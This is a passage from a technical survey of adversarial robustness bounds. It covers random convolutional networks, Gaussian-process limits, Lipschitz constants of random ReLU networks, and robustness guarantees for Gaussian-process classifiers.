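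Daniely says the theorem essentially matches the rate that Daniely and Shacham and later papers proved for fully connected networks. This is right about the rate, but the constant is poor. In the fully connected case, the orbit is the whole sphere of radius ‖x‖, so isoperimetry on the sphere applies directly. By the estimate for spherical caps in *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces*, points at an angle of more than t from a half-sphere have probability at most ½exp(−dt²/2). Applying this to both signs gives 95% at a relative distance of 4.4% instead of 20%. For the random linear classifier, which is the most robust balanced classifier on the sphere, the distance is 3.5%. Most of the 20% therefore comes from the method of proof.

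With more than one position, the orbit is no longer a sphere, because all the channel vectors rotate together. For evenly spread inputs with n larger than c, the bound is of order 1/c, which is worse than 1/√d by a factor of √(n/c). For parallel channel vectors, it is of order 1/√c, however many positions there are.

At this level of generality, 1/√c is the best possible rate. Suppose the first layer is linear with a one-position window, and the rest of the network averages over positions and takes a fixed linear combination of the channels. The output is then v·x̄, where x̄ is the average channel vector and v points in a random direction. If every position has the same channel vector, the smallest successful perturbation shifts all of them equally, and the relative distance is |v·x̄|/(‖v‖‖x̄‖). With 64 channels, its median is about 8% whether the image has a hundred positions or a million,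 because the output depends only on the c channel averages.

### Balance without odd activations

For the ReLU, f(−y) is not −f(y), so the symmetry argument allows one label to cover nearly the whole orbit. Daniely therefore proves that both labels cover a non-negligible share of it. The proof assumes that the network has a fixed number of convolutional layers with independent Gaussian weights and a linear output. It also assumes that all the channel vectors of x have the same length, and that the number of channels in every layer, including the input, grows faster than log d.

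1. Apply k random rotations to x, where k is √(ln c) rounded down. In high dimension, two random rotations of the same vector are nearly at right angles, so with probability tending to one, the cosine between any two versions of any channel vector is at most 1/2.
2. The ReLU kernel then keeps the k inputs apart. In the last hidden layer, after scaling, their representations have length about 1 and differ from each other by at least a constant that depends only on depth.
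3. Given those representations, the k outputs are jointly Gaussian. By Sudakov's inequality, the expected value of the largest is at least of order √(ln k), while its variance is at most a constant. As k grows, at least one output is positive with probability tending to one, and the same argument shows that at least one is negative.
4. If one label covered less than 1/k² of the orbit, k random points would all miss it with probability at least (1 − 1/k²)^k, which tends to one. That would contradict step 3, so with probability tending to one, each label covers at least 1/k², which is at least 1/ln c.

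The isoperimetric step then works as before, but with a share of 1/ln c in place of 1/2. The distance formula stays the same, and the failure probability becomes a vanishing term plus about 2exp(−aτ²/log²c) for some constant a > 0. For the failure probability to be small, τ must be a large multiple of log c.

This logarithm can be avoided. If a label covers a share p of the orbit, step 3 of the proof for odd activations multiplies the distance by 1/p. Applying concentration twice, as Mahloujifar and colleagues did for general distributions, instead requires τ = √(8 ln(1/p)) + √(8 ln(2/δ)) for a failure probability δ. With p = 1/ln c, τ grows only like √(log log c). For odd activations, where p = 1/2, the 95% value (δ = 0.05) falls from 10.9 to 7.8.

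The balance argument itself implies little about networks of ordinary size. With 512 channels, k is 2, and two outputs of a random ReLU network have opposite signs at most half the time. A k of 10 would require e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) channels.

### One small matrix per frequency

Daniely and Mehalel improve the relative distance to order 1/√d and show that one gradient step is enough. They rely on the three conditions used for fully connected networks: a small output, a long gradient, and a gradient that changes little near x. The third condition requires an upper bound on a convolutional layer's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. The matrix for a layer with 32 × 32 positions and 64 channels in and out is 65,536 × 65,536. Most of its entries are zero and the rest repeat, so standard bounds for matrices with independent entries do not apply.

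Fourier analysis splits this matrix into smaller matrices, one for each frequency. Suppose windows wrap around the edges of the image, so the last column is next to the first. Take an input whose channel vector at each position is a fixed vector v times the value of a wave e^(i·phase) at that position. A convolution is a weighted sum of shifts, and shifting a wave multiplies it by a constant, so the output before the activation is a wave of the same frequency with Pv in place of v. The matrix P is the sum of the weight matrices for the positions in the window, each multiplied by the wave's value at that offset.

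Each of the n frequencies has its own small matrix P. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) proved in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* that the layer's singular values are exactly those of the n small matrices taken together. In the example, 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64 replace the one with 65,536 rows. Computing the singular values then takes order nc²(c + log n) operations instead of order (nc)³. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) states the decomposition for layers with different numbers of input and output channels, where the small matrices are rectangular.

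If the weights are independent and Gaussian, the entries of each P are too, because each entry is a sum of independent weights, each multiplied by a number of absolute value 1. With the usual scaling, an entry has mean square 1/c, where c is the number of input channels. The largest singular value of a typical P with c′ output channels is then about 1 + √(c′/c), which is 2 when c′ = c.

Daniely and Mehalel need a bound that holds for all n blocks at once.

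1. For one frequency, choose a net of at most 30^(2c) inputs that comes within 0.1 of every input of length 1.
2. For a fixed input in the net, the output at each position is a Gaussian vector. The probability that it is much longer than expected is exponentially small in c, and small enough for a union bound over the net and all n positions.
3. Summing over positions bounds the output for every input in the net by 20. Allowing for the gaps between them raises the bound to about 22.
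4. A union bound over the n frequencies completes the proof. Each block fails with probability exponentially small in c, so c must be at least a constant times log n.

They also prove that no singular value is below 0.05 if each layer has at most 1/20,000 as many channels as the one before and the number of channels is at least 400 million times log n. The attack doesn't need this lower bound. Their theorem on singular values assumes that channel counts shrink from layer to layer, but they note that the upper bound holds as long as no layer has more than twice as many channels as the one before.

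Convolutions in real image networks rarely wrap around the image. Sedghi and colleagues point out that practical layers either pad the image with zeros or compute no output near the edges. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) notes that the Fourier decomposition fails with zero padding, but it can still give an upper bound on the largest singular value. A zero-padded convolution can be computed by surrounding the image with a border of zeros, applying the wrap-around convolution on the larger grid and keeping only the original positions. Neither adding zeros nor discarding positions increases a vector's Euclidean norm, so the largest singular value with zero padding is at most that of the wrap-around convolution on the larger grid.

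### One gradient step through a convolutional network

Daniely and Mehalel's main theorem concerns inputs whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value. The convolutional part has Gaussian weights with the usual scaling, and a final fully connected layer gives every unit at every position its own independent weight. For a large enough number of positions, one gradient step of constant length changes the sign of f with probability at least 0.95. If the norm of x is of order √d, the relative distance is of order 1/√d. The theorem assumes that:

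- the number of layers is fixed
- the activation has σ(0) = 0 and is twice differentiable, with bounded first and second derivatives
- σ′(t)² + σ′(−t)² is at least 2κ² for some κ > 0 and every t
- channel counts shrink from layer to layer, and each is at least a constant times log n.

These conditions exclude the ReLU, whose derivative jumps at zero, and the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out at both ends. They allow smooth variants of the ReLU such as the GELU, σ(t) = tΦ(t), which satisfies them with κ = 1/2.

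The mean square of the output grows by at most a constant factor per layer, so Markov's inequality bounds |f(x)|. To bound the gradient from below, the proof follows a fixed direction v through the layers. A weight vector and its negative are equally likely, and the condition on σ′ ensures that the activation has a slope of at least κ in absolute value for one of the two. Each layer therefore preserves at least a fixed fraction of the squared length of v, apart from a factor for the change in channel count, which cancels by the end. Averaging over random vectors of +1s and −1s gives a lower bound on the sum of squared entries of the network's derivative matrix, and the random final layer converts this into a lower bound on the length of the gradient.

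The proof uses the singular values to compare the gradients at x and at a nearby point y. Moving from x to y changes the vector of slopes σ′ in a layer by at most a constant times ‖x − y‖, because no layer stretches distances by more than a constant factor. The change in the gradient depends on each unit's change in slope multiplied by the derivative of f with respect to that unit's output. The largest of these derivatives is only of order √(log d) divided by the square root of the number of units in the last hidden layer, because the independent final weights spread the gradient over all positions. The change in the gradient therefore tends to zero as n grows. A bound on the largest singular value covers every direction at once, so this argument needs no net over the ball of nearby inputs.

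"Constant length" means only that the length doesn't grow with d. For example, a single convolutional layer with the activation ln(1 + eᵗ) − ln 2 satisfies the conditions with κ = 1/2 and a maximum slope of 1. The proof shows that |f(x)| is at most 10 and the gradient's length is at least 0.00068, which allows a step of up to about 29,500. That is shorter than an input of norm √d only if d exceeds 870 million. The true distances are surely far shorter. With a linear activation and ‖x‖ = √d, for example, |f(x)| and ‖∇f(x)‖ both have scale 1, and their ratio is typically about |z| for a standard normal z, as in fully connected networks.

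### Colour images with three channels

Neither theorem applies to the usual case, a colour image that enters a convolution with 3 × 3 windows. The image has three channels, and Daniely's theorem for odd activations excludes odd numbers of channels. Using c = 3 in the formula anyway gives a 95% distance of 10.9‖x‖_sp, which is at least 6.3 times the norm of x. For a grey image, where all three channels are equal, it is 10.9 times the norm. Better constants would not help, because the group of rotations of three-dimensional space has only three dimensions, too few for measure to concentrate.

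Typical image networks don't meet Daniely and Mehalel's conditions either. Their relaxed requirement allows at most six output channels in a layer with three input channels, but the first layer of an image network often has 64. Their lower bound on the gradient needs far more than 64 channels. It can fail with probability up to 2nℓ·exp(−0.005c), plus 1%, where n is the number of positions, ℓ is the number of convolutional layers and c is the smallest number of channels among those layers. With 1,024 positions and five layers, every layer needs about 2,770 channels to bring the first term below 1%.

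One way to avoid the first obstacle is to use large, non-overlapping windows. Suppose the first layer divides a 224 × 224 colour image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and multiplies each by the same random matrix. The 768 numbers in a patch can then serve as its channels, and Daniely's theorem applies if all the activations are odd. The 95% relative distance is between 2.8% and 39%, depending on how the patches vary. Natural patches are mostly smooth, which moves the bound towards the upper end. This regrouping fails with overlapping windows, because rotating the contents of one window also changes its neighbours.

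One could also apply either theorem to only the later layers, where there are more channels. That would show that a small change to the hidden representation flips the label, but that change might not correspond to any small change in the image.

Many image networks average over positions before the final layer, while Daniely and Mehalel give each position its own weight. Their rate can't hold for every input to a network that averages. For instance, the median relative distance is 50% in the earlier linear example with a uniformly coloured image and three channels.

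A bound on how fast the gradient changes is missing for a random ReLU network with three input channels and a separate output weight at every position. With one convolutional layer and ‖x‖ = √d, the mean squares of f(x) and of ‖∇f(x)‖ are both 1/2 for any number of channels, which again suggests an adversarial distance of about |z|. But each first-layer filter has only 27 weights and acts at every position, so the units that share it can switch on or off together. Neither theorem limits how many units switch together over that distance.

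## Lower bounds on the adversarial distance of a Gaussian process

Unlike an existence result, a robustness guarantee has to cover every point near x, including points that no known attack would try. In the infinite-width limit, this can be done with standard tools for bounding the largest value of a Gaussian process over a region. De Palma and colleagues used them to prove a guarantee for almost any combination of convolutional layers, fully connected layers, skip connections and pooling. Their guarantee applies to three-channel colour images, which the existence results for convolutional networks do not cover. The input x is fixed, and all probabilities are over the random function f.

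### Two conditions on the kernel

The kernel distance ρ(x, y) is the standard deviation of f(x) − f(y). The guarantee applies to any mean-zero Gaussian process for which some constants C and M satisfy, for all x and y,

1. √K(x, x) ≥ C‖x‖₂,
2. ρ(x, y) ≤ MC‖x − y‖₂.

Condition 1 makes the typical output at x large, and condition 2 limits how much the output typically changes between x and y. A large M therefore allows f to vary quickly relative to its typical size. The random linear classifier meets both conditions with equality when C = 1/√d and M = 1. No process that meets both conditions everywhere can have a smaller M.

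De Palma and colleagues check the conditions for ReLU networks one layer at a time. If the outputs of one layer at x and y have correlation t, the next layer gives them correlation

Ψ(t) = (√(1 − t²) + (π − arccos t)t)/π,

which is never less than t. Relative to the size of the outputs, a ReLU layer can therefore only bring x and y closer together. Biases increase the variance at x and cancel in f(x) − f(y), and a skip connection adds two kernels that both satisfy the conditions. So M = 1 for every network of this type without pooling, whatever its depth, filter sizes and weight variances.

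They add that the results extend easily to other activations. For a bounded activation such as the hyperbolic tangent, condition 1 cannot hold for every x, because the variance of the output stays bounded as x grows. But the main proof uses condition 1 only at the input under attack. For one hidden layer of hyperbolic tangents and ‖x‖₂ = √d, the conditions hold in this weaker sense with M ≈ 1.6.

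### The ℓ1 guarantee

The theorem concerns the ℓ1 ball of radius r around x. With probability at least 1 − δ, f has no zero in the ball, and hence no change of label, if

r ≤ δ√π·‖x‖₂ / (M(12√(ln 4d) + 8 ln d·√(ln 2d) + 2√π)).

The proof splits f into a part that the value f(x) determines and a random remainder, then shows that the remainder is too small to change the sign.

1. **Condition on the value at x.** Suppose f(x) = a > 0. Then f(y) = a·K(x, y)/K(x, x) − g(y), where g is a mean-zero Gaussian process that does not depend on a. By the two conditions, K(x, y)/K(x, x) is at least 1 − Mr/‖x‖₂ throughout the ball. So the label can change only if g reaches a(1 − Mr/‖x‖₂) somewhere in the ball.
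2. **Bound the expected maximum of g.** Dudley's entropy integral bounds it by 8√2 times the integral of √(ln N(ε)) over all ε > 0, where N(ε) is the number of balls of radius ε, in kernel distance, that it takes to cover the region. Conditioning never increases the kernel distance, so by condition 2 it is enough to count Euclidean balls. For the ℓ1 ball of radius 1, the integral is at most A = ¾√(ln 4d) + ½ ln d·√(ln 2d), which makes the expected maximum of g at most 8√2·A·MCr.
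3. **Bound the fluctuations.** By the Borell–TIS inequality, the maximum of g exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/(2s²)), where s² is the largest variance of g at any single point of the ball. Here s is at most MCr. The inequality does not contain the dimension or the number of points.
4. **Integrate over the value at x.** If |f(x)| is too small for step 3 to help, count the draw as a failure. The probability density of |f(x)| is at most √(2/π)/(C‖x‖₂), so these draws are rare. Adding the failures that step 3 allows for larger |f(x)| gives a total of at most (16A/√π + 1)·Mr/(‖x‖₂ − Mr). Setting this equal to δ and simplifying gives the theorem.

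Step 2 depends on the shape of the ℓ1 ball. Its corners are at distance 1 from the centre, but the ball is very thin in most directions. Rounding every coordinate towards zero to a multiple of 1/m, with m about 1/ε², moves a point of the ball by a Euclidean distance of at most 1/√m, which is about ε. The rounded points therefore cover the ball to within about ε, and there are only about (2d)^(1/ε²) of them. The logarithm of this number is ln(2d)/ε², whereas for a Euclidean ball the logarithm of the covering number is proportional to d.

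(The printed evaluation of the integral replaces the square root of a sum with a product of square roots. Correcting this shortens the radius by less than 1% at d = 3,072.)

### How large the guaranteed radius is

For d = 3,072, entries of ±1, M = 1 and δ = 10%, the guaranteed ℓ1 radius is 0.043. A random linear classifier has an ℓ1 adversarial distance below 1.9 in 10% of draws, so the theorem underestimates this distance by a factor of about 44 for a process that meets its conditions exactly.

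De Palma and colleagues convert the guarantee to other norms by dividing the radius by √d for ℓ2 and by d for ℓ∞. In the example, the relative distance is 0.0014% in all three norms.

They acknowledge that the constant is not sharp and attribute the loss to Dudley's theorem and the covering estimate, which they call the best tools available. The random linear classifier supports this explanation. Step 2 bounds its expected maximum by about 160MCr, while the true value is about 3.7MCr, and this gap accounts for nearly all of the factor of 44.

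The Sudakov–Fernique inequality, which compares two mean-zero Gaussian processes, works much better here. If the difference between any two values of the first process has a variance no larger than that of the corresponding difference in the second, then the expected maximum of the first is no larger than that of the second. Condition 2 lets us compare g with the random linear function MC(z·y), where z has independent standard normal coordinates. Over a ball of radius r around x, the expected maximum of z·(y − x) is r times the expected largest absolute value among z's coordinates in ℓ1, at most r√d in ℓ2, and about 0.8rd in ℓ∞. The other steps stay the same and give a bound for each norm without converting from another norm.

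| Norm | De Palma and colleagues' radius | Radius with Sudakov–Fernique in step 2 | 10th percentile, random linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.043 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| ℓ2 | 0.00077 | 0.122 | 0.126 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.000014 | 0.0027 | 0.0028 |

In ℓ2 with ‖x‖₂ = √d, the improved radius is about 1.25δ/M in high dimension. This is the best possible for M = 1 and small δ, because a random linear classifier has a boundary within distance r of x with probability about 0.8r. So in the infinite-width limit, a random ReLU network without pooling is hardly more likely than a random linear classifier to have a boundary very close to x, regardless of its depth.

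The improved ℓ1 radius is of order √(d/ln d), while the original has an extra factor of ln d in the denominator. The group's earlier work on random networks that classify bit strings found the same order for the number of bits separating an input from the boundary.

### A direction fixed in advance

The second half of the theorem concerns the line segment from x to x + rv, where v is a unit vector fixed before f is drawn. De Palma and colleagues count the zeros of f on this segment to bound the probability that it meets a boundary.

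1. Divide f at each point of the segment by its standard deviation there. This leaves the zeros where they are and gives a process with variance 1 everywhere.
2. For such a process, Rice's formula says that the expected number of zeros on the segment is 1/π times the integral of the standard deviation of its derivative.
3. By the two kernel conditions, that standard deviation is at most 2M/(‖x‖₂ − r).
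4. The probability of at least one zero is no greater than the expected number of zeros, which is therefore at most 2Mr/(π(‖x‖₂ − r)).

For M = 1 and a step of 10% of the input's norm, the bound is 7.1%, regardless of d. For a random linear classifier and a direction at right angles to x, the exact probability is arctan(0.1)/π, or 3.2%. Most of the difference comes from step 3, where the triangle inequality loosens the bound by a factor of two.

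The same step almost always succeeds in the worst direction. For a CIFAR-10 image with ‖x‖₂ = √d, 10% of the norm is a distance of 5.5. An adversary who knows the weights of the random linear classifier fails to reach the boundary within that distance only about three times in 100 million.

The direction may be random, as long as it is independent of f, so the result applies to random noise. Averaged over networks, at most 7% of directions from x lead to a different label within a distance of 10% of the norm of x.

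### Pooling

A pooling layer adds up the outputs at several neighbouring positions. De Palma and colleagues show that with pooling the conditions hold for

M = √(number of input positions / number of positions just before the final flattening),

where flattening turns the remaining grid into a single vector. One 2 × 2 pooling layer gives M = 2. Averaging over the whole grid at the end gives M = 32 for a CIFAR-10 image and M = 224 for a 224 × 224 image. The guaranteed radius shrinks by the same factor.

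The bound allows for two extremes at once. Pooling over b positions can multiply the squared kernel distance by b, because small changes at all b positions can add up in the same direction. The variance of the output is guaranteed not to fall, but it might not rise, because the original outputs at those positions could be uncorrelated.

Suppose each pooling block has one bright position and the rest of the image is black. The typical output then comes from the bright positions alone, and an adversary can add the same faint colour to all the black ones. The squared length of this change and its effect on the output both grow like b, so the effect per unit of length grows like √b.

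Most images are less extreme. Suppose that every position has a channel vector of the same length, and that a ReLU layer with one-position windows precedes the pooling. The correlation between the outputs at two positions is Ψ(t), where t is the cosine of the angle between their channel vectors. The power series of Ψ begins 1/π + t/2 + t²/(2π) and has no negative coefficients. Every power of t also has a nonnegative average over all pairs of positions in a block. The average correlation is therefore at least 1/π, and pooling multiplies the variance by at least b/π. For such an image the conditions hold at x with M at most √π ≈ 1.8, however large the blocks are. The factor of 224 therefore reflects the worst images, and it is little evidence of whether pooling makes networks less robust on typical ones.

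### Whether the upper and lower bounds meet

De Palma and colleagues call 1/√d "the universal scaling" of the smallest adversarial perturbation relative to the input. They argue that their lower bound matches the upper bounds that Gilmer, Fawzi, Shafahi, Mahloujifar and their colleagues derived from high-dimensional geometry.

But the lower bound concerns the adversarial distance of a particular x. The geometric bounds are probabilities over inputs and allow exceptions, so they place no upper limit on that distance.

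The claimed scaling also does not hold at every depth, although the lower bound does, with M = 1. Bartlett and colleagues proved that very deep random ReLU networks can give every input the same label. In that case the adversarial distances are infinite, which satisfies the lower bound but contradicts the scaling.

For fully connected networks of fixed depth, later existence results supply the missing upper bound. The first, by Daniely and Schacham, appeared a few months after the first version of the lower bound. Only Montanari and Wu's theorem extends to the infinite-width limit. Together with the lower bound, this theorem shows that the ℓ2 adversarial distance of an input of norm √d is of constant order with high probability.

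The gradient step also determines the adversarial distance in the other norms, up to logarithmic factors. A step of ℓ2 length r has ℓ1 length at most r√d, which is the right order relative to ‖x‖₁ = d. For ℓ∞, the general inequality ‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ is too weak by a factor of √d, but the gradient of a random fully connected network points in a nearly uniformly random direction. Its largest coordinate is therefore only about √(2 ln d/d) times its ℓ2 length, so the gradient step is short in ℓ∞ too.

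The lower bound covers many convolutional networks, including ReLU networks with three-channel inputs, for which no existence theorem gives a matching upper bound.

### Distances in random networks

De Palma and colleagues tested the scaling on random residual networks, which are convolutional networks with skip connections. At each input dimension, up to about 10,000, they drew 200 networks and attacked each at 10 random images. The images had three channels and pixel values uniform between 0 and 1. For each norm, they ran three or four attack algorithms with various settings and kept the nearest adversarial example found.

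The median distance grew like √d in ℓ1, stayed constant in ℓ2 and shrank like 1/√d in ℓ∞. The fit was good from about d = 100. These networks had 32 to 128 channels, and some of their layers skipped positions, which the theorem's setup does not include, so the scaling holds somewhat beyond the conditions of the proof.

An attack gives only an upper bound on the adversarial distance, so it cannot confirm a lower bound on its own. For a random image with d = 3,072 and pixels between 0 and 1, which has norm 32, the random linear classifier has a median ℓ2 distance of 0.39. In the infinite-width limit, the bound with the Sudakov–Fernique inequality puts the median for any fully connected ReLU network at 0.35 or more, while the original theorem gives only 0.002. The measured medians for random networks with two hidden layers of 100 units are below 0.5 at every dimension plotted. Better attacks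 therefore could not reduce these medians by much, at least if 100 units are enough for the limit to be accurate.

De Palma and colleagues found the same scaling in a plain convolutional network and in one modelled on LeNet, an early digit classifier. The LeNet-style network was the only one of the four architectures with pooling layers, and its theoretical M is 4. Yet its plotted ℓ2 distances reach about 1.5, compared with roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for the others. This is probably because pixels between 0 and 1 share a large constant part, which pooling adds up coherently, so the output grows faster than the gradient.

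The same paper reports attacks on trained networks and extends the guarantee to Bayesian training, assuming that a random network of the same kind generated the labels.

### Lipschitz constants of finite networks

A bound on the slope of f gives a robustness guarantee that doesn't require the infinite-width limit. The ℓp Lipschitz constant of f, written Lipₚ, is the largest value of |f(y) − f(x)|/‖y − x‖ₚ over all pairs of distinct inputs. A perturbation must change f by at least |f(x)| to change the label at x, so the ℓp adversarial distance is at least |f(x)|/Lipₚ.

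The size of Lipₚ for random ReLU networks is the subject of Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*. Their networks have ℓ hidden layers of width m, hidden weights of variance 2/m and output weights of variance 1. With this scaling, f(x) typically has the size of ‖x‖₂ and the gradient at a given input has length about √d. If there are no biases and m is at least a constant times dℓ⁶ ln(eℓ), then with probability at least 1 − exp(−c·d ln(eℓ)) for some constant c > 0, the Lipschitz constants are, up to constant factors,

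- √(d ln(eℓ)) for p between 1 and 2,
- d^(1−1/p)·√(ln(eℓ)) for p of 2 or more, including d√(ln(eℓ)) for p = ∞.

A guarantee also requires a lower bound on |f(x)|. Given the hidden layers, f(x) is a normal variable whose standard deviation is the length of the last hidden layer's output. Dirksen and colleagues show that this length is at least half of ‖x‖₂ with high probability. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ minus an exponentially small term, |f(x)| is at least 0.6δ‖x‖₂ and the adversarial distance is at least 0.6δ‖x‖₂/Lipₚ.

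For ‖x‖₂ = √d and a fixed number of layers, this gives lower bounds on the adversarial distance of a constant times δ in ℓ2 and a constant times δ/√d in ℓ∞, the same orders as for the Gaussian process. The constants are unspecified, so the argument gives no numerical radius for a CIFAR-10 image. It does apply at finite width, and a single bound on Lipₚ holds for every input, so only the size of f(x) has to be checked for each input.

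In ℓ1 the same argument is much too pessimistic. Its lower bound is of constant order, while the adversarial distance for the Gaussian process is about √d/√(ln d). The ℓ1 Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value that any coordinate of the gradient takes at any input. At a fixed input with d = 3,072, the largest coordinate of a typical gradient is about 3.7. But the number of inputs on the sphere with nearly unrelated gradients is exponential in d, and the maximum of one coordinate over that many draws is of order √d, or 55. So at some input on the sphere, changing a single pixel is about as effective as following a typical gradient. That input is probably far from x and therefore irrelevant to the adversarial distance at x.

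The factor √(ln(eℓ)) has a similar origin. The slope of a network with ℓ hidden layers stays roughly the same over an angle of about 1/ℓ, so the sphere has roughly ℓᵈ unrelated gradients. The maximum of that many normal variables is about √(2d ln ℓ). To prove the upper bound, Dirksen and colleagues condition on the hidden weights and apply Dudley's integral to the output weights. They cover the sphere with a net and bound how many units switch on or off within each small piece. Their matching lower bound shows that the dependence on depth is real. The guarantee for the Gaussian process has no such factor because it limits the total change of f across a ball, and the steepest slopes last only for very short distances.

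This is a large improvement on earlier bounds for finite networks. A previous paper from the same group had a factor exponential in the number of layers, as did the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. If the biases are drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution with bounded density and light tails, the new upper bound on Lip₂ becomes √d·(√ℓ + √(ln m)), up to a constant, so the guarantee weakens with width as well as depth. Dirksen and colleagues prove no lower bound of that size, so the extra loss may come from the proof.

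A large Lipschitz constant does not show that x has an adversarial example nearby. The very deep networks of Bartlett and colleagues are wide enough for the new theorem to apply, so their ℓ2 Lipschitz constants are at least of order √(d ln ℓ). Yet with high probability, such a network gives every nonzero input the same label.

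## Misclassification bounds for Gaussian processes fitted to data

The lower bounds for random functions assume a mean of zero at every input. Fitting a Gaussian process to training data gives it a mean that follows the labels and lowers its variance near the training inputs. As before, the posterior mean is m(x) = k(x)ᵀα, where α = (K_N + s²I)⁻¹t. This is a weighted sum α₁K(x₁, x) + … + α_N K(x_N, x) of the kernel values between x and the training inputs. The variance formula extends to the posterior covariance between f(x) and f(y), which is K(x, y) − k(x)ᵀ(K_N + s²I)⁻¹k(y).

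We can get a classifier from this posterior by drawing a single function f and using its sign, or by averaging over all draws. To average, a link function such as the logistic curve turns each value of f(x) into a class probability, and the label is "+" if the average probability exceeds 1/2. If the link treats the two classes alike, this happens exactly when the posterior mean m(x) is positive, so the variance affects the averaged classifier's confidence but not its label. A single draw is rougher than the mean and can have adversarial examples where the averaged classifier has none.

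Four lines of work bound different quantities:

- Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, bound the probability that a posterior draw changes by more than a given amount anywhere in a region.
- Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, compute the range of the averaged class probability over a region.
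- Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, bound how far a change to a few input coordinates can move the posterior mean.
- Maeshima and Otsuka (2024), in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, bound the probability that a posterior draw gives the wrong label at one perturbed point.

### A posterior draw over a whole region

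Cardelli and colleagues fix an input x, a region T that contains it and a threshold a. They bound the probability that f(x) − f(y) exceeds a for at least one y in T.

1. Let A be the largest drop in the posterior mean, m(x) − m(y), over T.
2. Subtract the mean. What remains is a mean-zero Gaussian process, and Dudley's entropy integral gives an upper bound B on its expected maximum over T.
3. Let V be the largest variance of f(x) − f(y) over T. If a is larger than A + B, the Borell–TIS inequality bounds the probability by exp(−(a − A − B)²/(2V)).

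De Palma and colleagues later used the same two tools on random networks. The bound from step 3 also leads to a bound on labels. If f(x) is above a and f drops by at most a, then f stays positive throughout T. The chance that a draw gives some point of T the label "−" is therefore at most the chance that f(x) ≤ a plus the bound from step 3, and a can be chosen to minimize this total.

Computing A and V requires optimising over T. Cardelli and colleagues bound the kernel above and below by simple functions, propagate these bounds through the posterior formulas, and tighten the result by dividing T into smaller pieces. In the worst case, the computation needed for this refinement grows exponentially with the input dimension. Dudley's integral also gives a loose bound. For a random linear function on a box, their version of B is about 20 times the true expected maximum in any dimension.

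Their digit experiments therefore altered one patch of an image at a time. They fitted a Gaussian process with the kernel of a two-hidden-layer ReLU network to 1,000 MNIST digits, used a feature detector to pick out patches, and let every pixel in a patch change by up to 0.05 or 0.15. Going from 0.05 to 0.15 almost doubled the bound for some patches and hardly changed it for others. A patch's prominence, according to the detector, had no clear relation to how robust the prediction was to changes in that patch.

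They also looked for the point near each image with the highest posterior variance. This maximum, relative to the variance at the image itself, rose as the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 digits and fell quickly to a plateau as the number of kernel layers increased. Defences that reject high-variance inputs may therefore work less well for deeper kernels, though the evidence comes from one patch in each of three images.

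### The range of the averaged probability

Blaas and colleagues study the averaged classifier, so their result has no failure probability. If the average probability of "+" is above 1/2 everywhere in T, then T contains no adversarial example.

Classification complicates the posterior. The labels are not noisy real-valued measurements of f, so the exact posterior is no longer Gaussian. Blaas and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian approximation and prove their guarantee for the classifier that results. To find the lowest probability in a region, they

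1. bound the posterior mean and variance over the region by solving linear and quadratic programmes,
2. divide the possible values of f into intervals, and use the bounds from step 1 to limit the probability that f falls in each one,
3. combine the intervals into a lower bound on the average class probability, and evaluate the classifier at a point of the region for an upper bound,
4. split the region in two and repeat, always working on the piece with the lowest bound, until the upper and lower bounds differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

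The procedure always finishes, and stopping it early still gives a valid bound. In the worst case, its running time is exponential in the number of coordinates that may vary. On images of the digits 3 and 8, Blaas and colleagues varied ten pixels in one example and three in another.

In both examples, the method found an adversarial example that a gradient attack missed, even when the attack could change the chosen pixels by their full range. The same happened on a two-dimensional data set, at a point where the gradient led away from the nearest boundary. Montanari and Wu's theorem on single gradient steps does not apply here, because it concerns random networks and requires many coordinates to change at once.

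The choice of Gaussian approximation also affected robustness. On the two-dimensional data and the digits, expectation propagation, which matches the posterior globally, made the classifier about five times as robust as the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the posterior's peak. The gap was smallest for spam e-mails. Blaas and colleagues also measured how far each approximation was from a long sampling run. The distances for expectation propagation and Laplace were 0.14 and 1.04 on the two-dimensional data, 0.32 and 0.52 on the digits, and 0.32 and 0.35 on spam. The better approximation coincided with greater robustness each time, but there were only three data sets. A longer follow-up by Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021) added clothing images from FashionMNIST and reached the same conclusion.

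### Changes to a few coordinates

Cardelli, Blaas and their colleagues prove guarantees that hold near one chosen input. Smith and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every starting point, against an adversary who can change a few coordinates by any amount within the input domain. Their motivating example is an attacker who puts stickers on road signs.

For these bounds, an attack counts as successful only if it changes a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other. A prediction is confident if the posterior mean is below the 5th percentile, or above the 95th, of its values at the training inputs. A fixed probability such as 95% would be a poor threshold, because heavy regularisation can shrink all outputs until no input reaches it, and the classifier would then look perfectly robust.

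The method uses the posterior mean only, written as a weighted sum of Gaussian-shaped kernels.

1. Choose one coordinate and cut the input domain into slices.
2. For each training input xᵢ, bound how much the term αᵢK(xᵢ, x) can rise as x moves along that coordinate from one slice to another.
3. Add up these rises, which gives a sum of Gaussian bumps in the remaining coordinates, and bound its peak. Take the largest value over all pairs of slices and both directions.
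4. Repeat for every coordinate. The n largest results add up to a bound on what any change to n coordinates can achieve.

If the total for n coordinates is smaller than the gap between the two percentiles, every successful attack must change more than n coordinates. On 8 × 8 images of the digits 3 and 5, this guaranteed that a successful attack must change at least three pixels. The guarantee for logistic regression was two pixels, and its accuracy was about 70%, compared with more than 80% for the Gaussian process. On full-size images of 0 and 1, the best setting guaranteed that an attack must change at least 76 of the 475 pixels in use, with perfect test accuracy.

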